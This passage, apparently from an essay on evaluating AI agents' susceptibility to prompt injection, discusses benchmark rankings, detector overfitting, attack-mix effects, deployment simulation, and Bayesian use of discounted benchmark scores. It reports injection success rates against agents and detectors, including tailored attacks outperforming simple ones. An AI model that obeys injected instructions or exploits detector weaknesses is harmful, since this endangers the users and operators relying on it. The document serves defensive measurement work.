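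Such errors may distort the measured rates more than the ranking of models. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the ranking stayed largely the same throughout. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same attacks in several ways. The best attack method changed with the scoring, but the same model, out of only three, was the most vulnerable each time. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied models that sort search results and found that success rates on one dataset explained about 94% of the variation on others.

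Results for detectors are much worse. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of them on several benchmarks. The best detector on the BIPIA benchmark had been trained on BIPIA's inputs, and it caught only 2% of the injections in AgentDojo at a 1% false alarm rate. Another caught 72% of the injections in AgentDojo but 15% in a third benchmark. Detectors are easier to fit to one test than large general models are, but developers also train agents against injections, which could produce the same effect.

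Two agents can rank differently in real use than on a benchmark if the mix of attacks differs, even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose simple attacks succeed 1% of the time against agent A and 3% against agent B, while tailored attacks succeed 15% and 10% of the time. Attacks then succeed less often against A overall only if fewer than about 29% of them are tailored.

| Share of tailored attacks | Agent A | Agent B |
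|---|---|---|
| 80% (benchmark) | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| 5% (use) | 1.7% | 3.4% |

B is better whenever more than 29% of the attacks are tailored, and A is better otherwise. Benchmarks are therefore fairly good evidence of large differences, such as the seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models in the contest, but poor evidence for choosing between two models with similar scores. An operator also can't learn from a correct ranking whether the best model is safe enough to make payments.

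### Testing a benchmark as a stand-in for field results

Medical researchers often measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes. Kaur notes that this is justified only if the convenient measure predicts the outcome in the patients concerned. The equivalent test for an injection benchmark is whether, across many models, its scores predict how susceptible each model is to injection in real use.

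Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of predicting how a new model would behave in ChatGPT, looking at kinds of misbehaviour unrelated to prompt injection. The first method tested the model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second, deployment simulation, took a random sample of real conversations, had the new model write the next response, and counted the failures. The researchers then measured the actual rates after release. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts, which is about what chance would give.

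The simulation's rate estimates were less reliable. For one behaviour, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and very little from changes in what users asked. This suggests that operators who replay injections should take particular care to reproduce the agent's software and tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools of a coding agent, with access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

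In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average. Within each category of misbehaviour, the predicted ranking of the models correlated with their ranking in real use at 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. Errors were about 37 times as large for the categories most relevant to agents, and prompt injection was not among the categories.

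The same approach could work for injections:

1. Choose several models already in use, and write down a prediction for each from its benchmark results, reweighted to the field mix.
2. Measure each model's field susceptibility from logs, with the same unit and the same judge as the benchmark.
3. Fit a straight line between the logarithms of the benchmark scores and the logarithms of the field rates.
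4. Use the line to predict the rate for a model that played no part in the fit, and check the prediction later.

A slope of 1 would mean that halving the benchmark score halves the field rate. With a slope of 0.5, the score would have to fall to a quarter to halve the field rate. Because zero has no logarithm, Williams and colleagues adjust for models with no field failures by adding half a failure and one trial, which turns 0 in 80 into 0.6%. They also compare their predictions with a simple guess of no change from the previous model, and the simulation did not clearly beat that guess overall. Predictions from an injection benchmark should have to beat that guess too, because attack success rates and field failures could both decline over time without one predicting the other.

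The main obstacle to checking benchmark scores against failure rates in use is that agents encounter too few injections. If one agent fails on 1% of injections and another on 2%, and each encounters 80, the worse agent will record more failures only 57% of the time. Even a perfect benchmark could therefore appear to predict badly. An operator needs roughly ten failures, or 590 encounters, to estimate a failure rate of 1.7% to within a factor of about two. At eight encounters per million pages, each model would have to process 74 million pages. Only developers and very large operators have that much data, although replays of captured attacks could serve as an intermediate check.

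Passing this test once isn't permanent proof, because developers may later train their models on the benchmark. Scores may then improve without any change in failure rates in use, as happened with the detector trained on BIPIA.

### Using a discounted benchmark as a prior

An operator with a benchmark result and 80 clean encounters can combine them with Bayesian inference. The operator reweights the benchmark result to match the mix of attacks in real use, reduces its weight to allow for differences between tests and use, and then uses it as the prior.

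In the running example, the benchmark has 1,000 attacks and the reweighted estimate is 1.7%. Because only 200 of the attacks were simple, this estimate is about as precise as one from 370 attacks in the field mix. Setting N to 370 in Reznik's formula for old records, 1/E = 1/N + 2D, gives E, the number of encounters the benchmark should count as. If the true field rate is three times the estimate, D is 0.016 and E is 29. If the true rate is a third of the estimate, E is 57. A threefold error is plausible, since it is about the average that Sheahan and Carroll found for other behaviours.

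The table adds the benchmark evidence to a uniform prior and then updates on the 80 clean encounters.

| Benchmark evidence | Counts as | Mean susceptibility | 95% probability that it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 encounters | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Reweighted score of 1.7%, discounted | 30 | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Reweighted score of 1.7%, full weight | 370 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Raw score of 12.2%, discounted | 30 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
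| Raw score of 12.2%, full weight | 1,000 | 11% | 13% |

If the raw score gets full weight, the 1,000 test attacks far outweigh the 80 real encounters in the estimate. The discounted and reweighted score hardly changes the operator's estimate from the log, so it is most useful before the agent has met any attacks. It then gives an upper bound of 12% on the failure rate, compared with 95% from the uniform prior alone.

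A fixed discount doesn't adjust when field data contradict the benchmark. An operator can instead assign an 80% probability to the reweighted benchmark at full weight and 20% to the uniform prior, then update these probabilities with the field data. If the agent then fails in 8 of 80 encounters, the probability of the uniform prior rises from 20% to about 80%. The combined estimate of susceptibility is 9.5%, close to the 10% failure rate in the log. Trusting the benchmark completely would have given an estimate of 3.4%.
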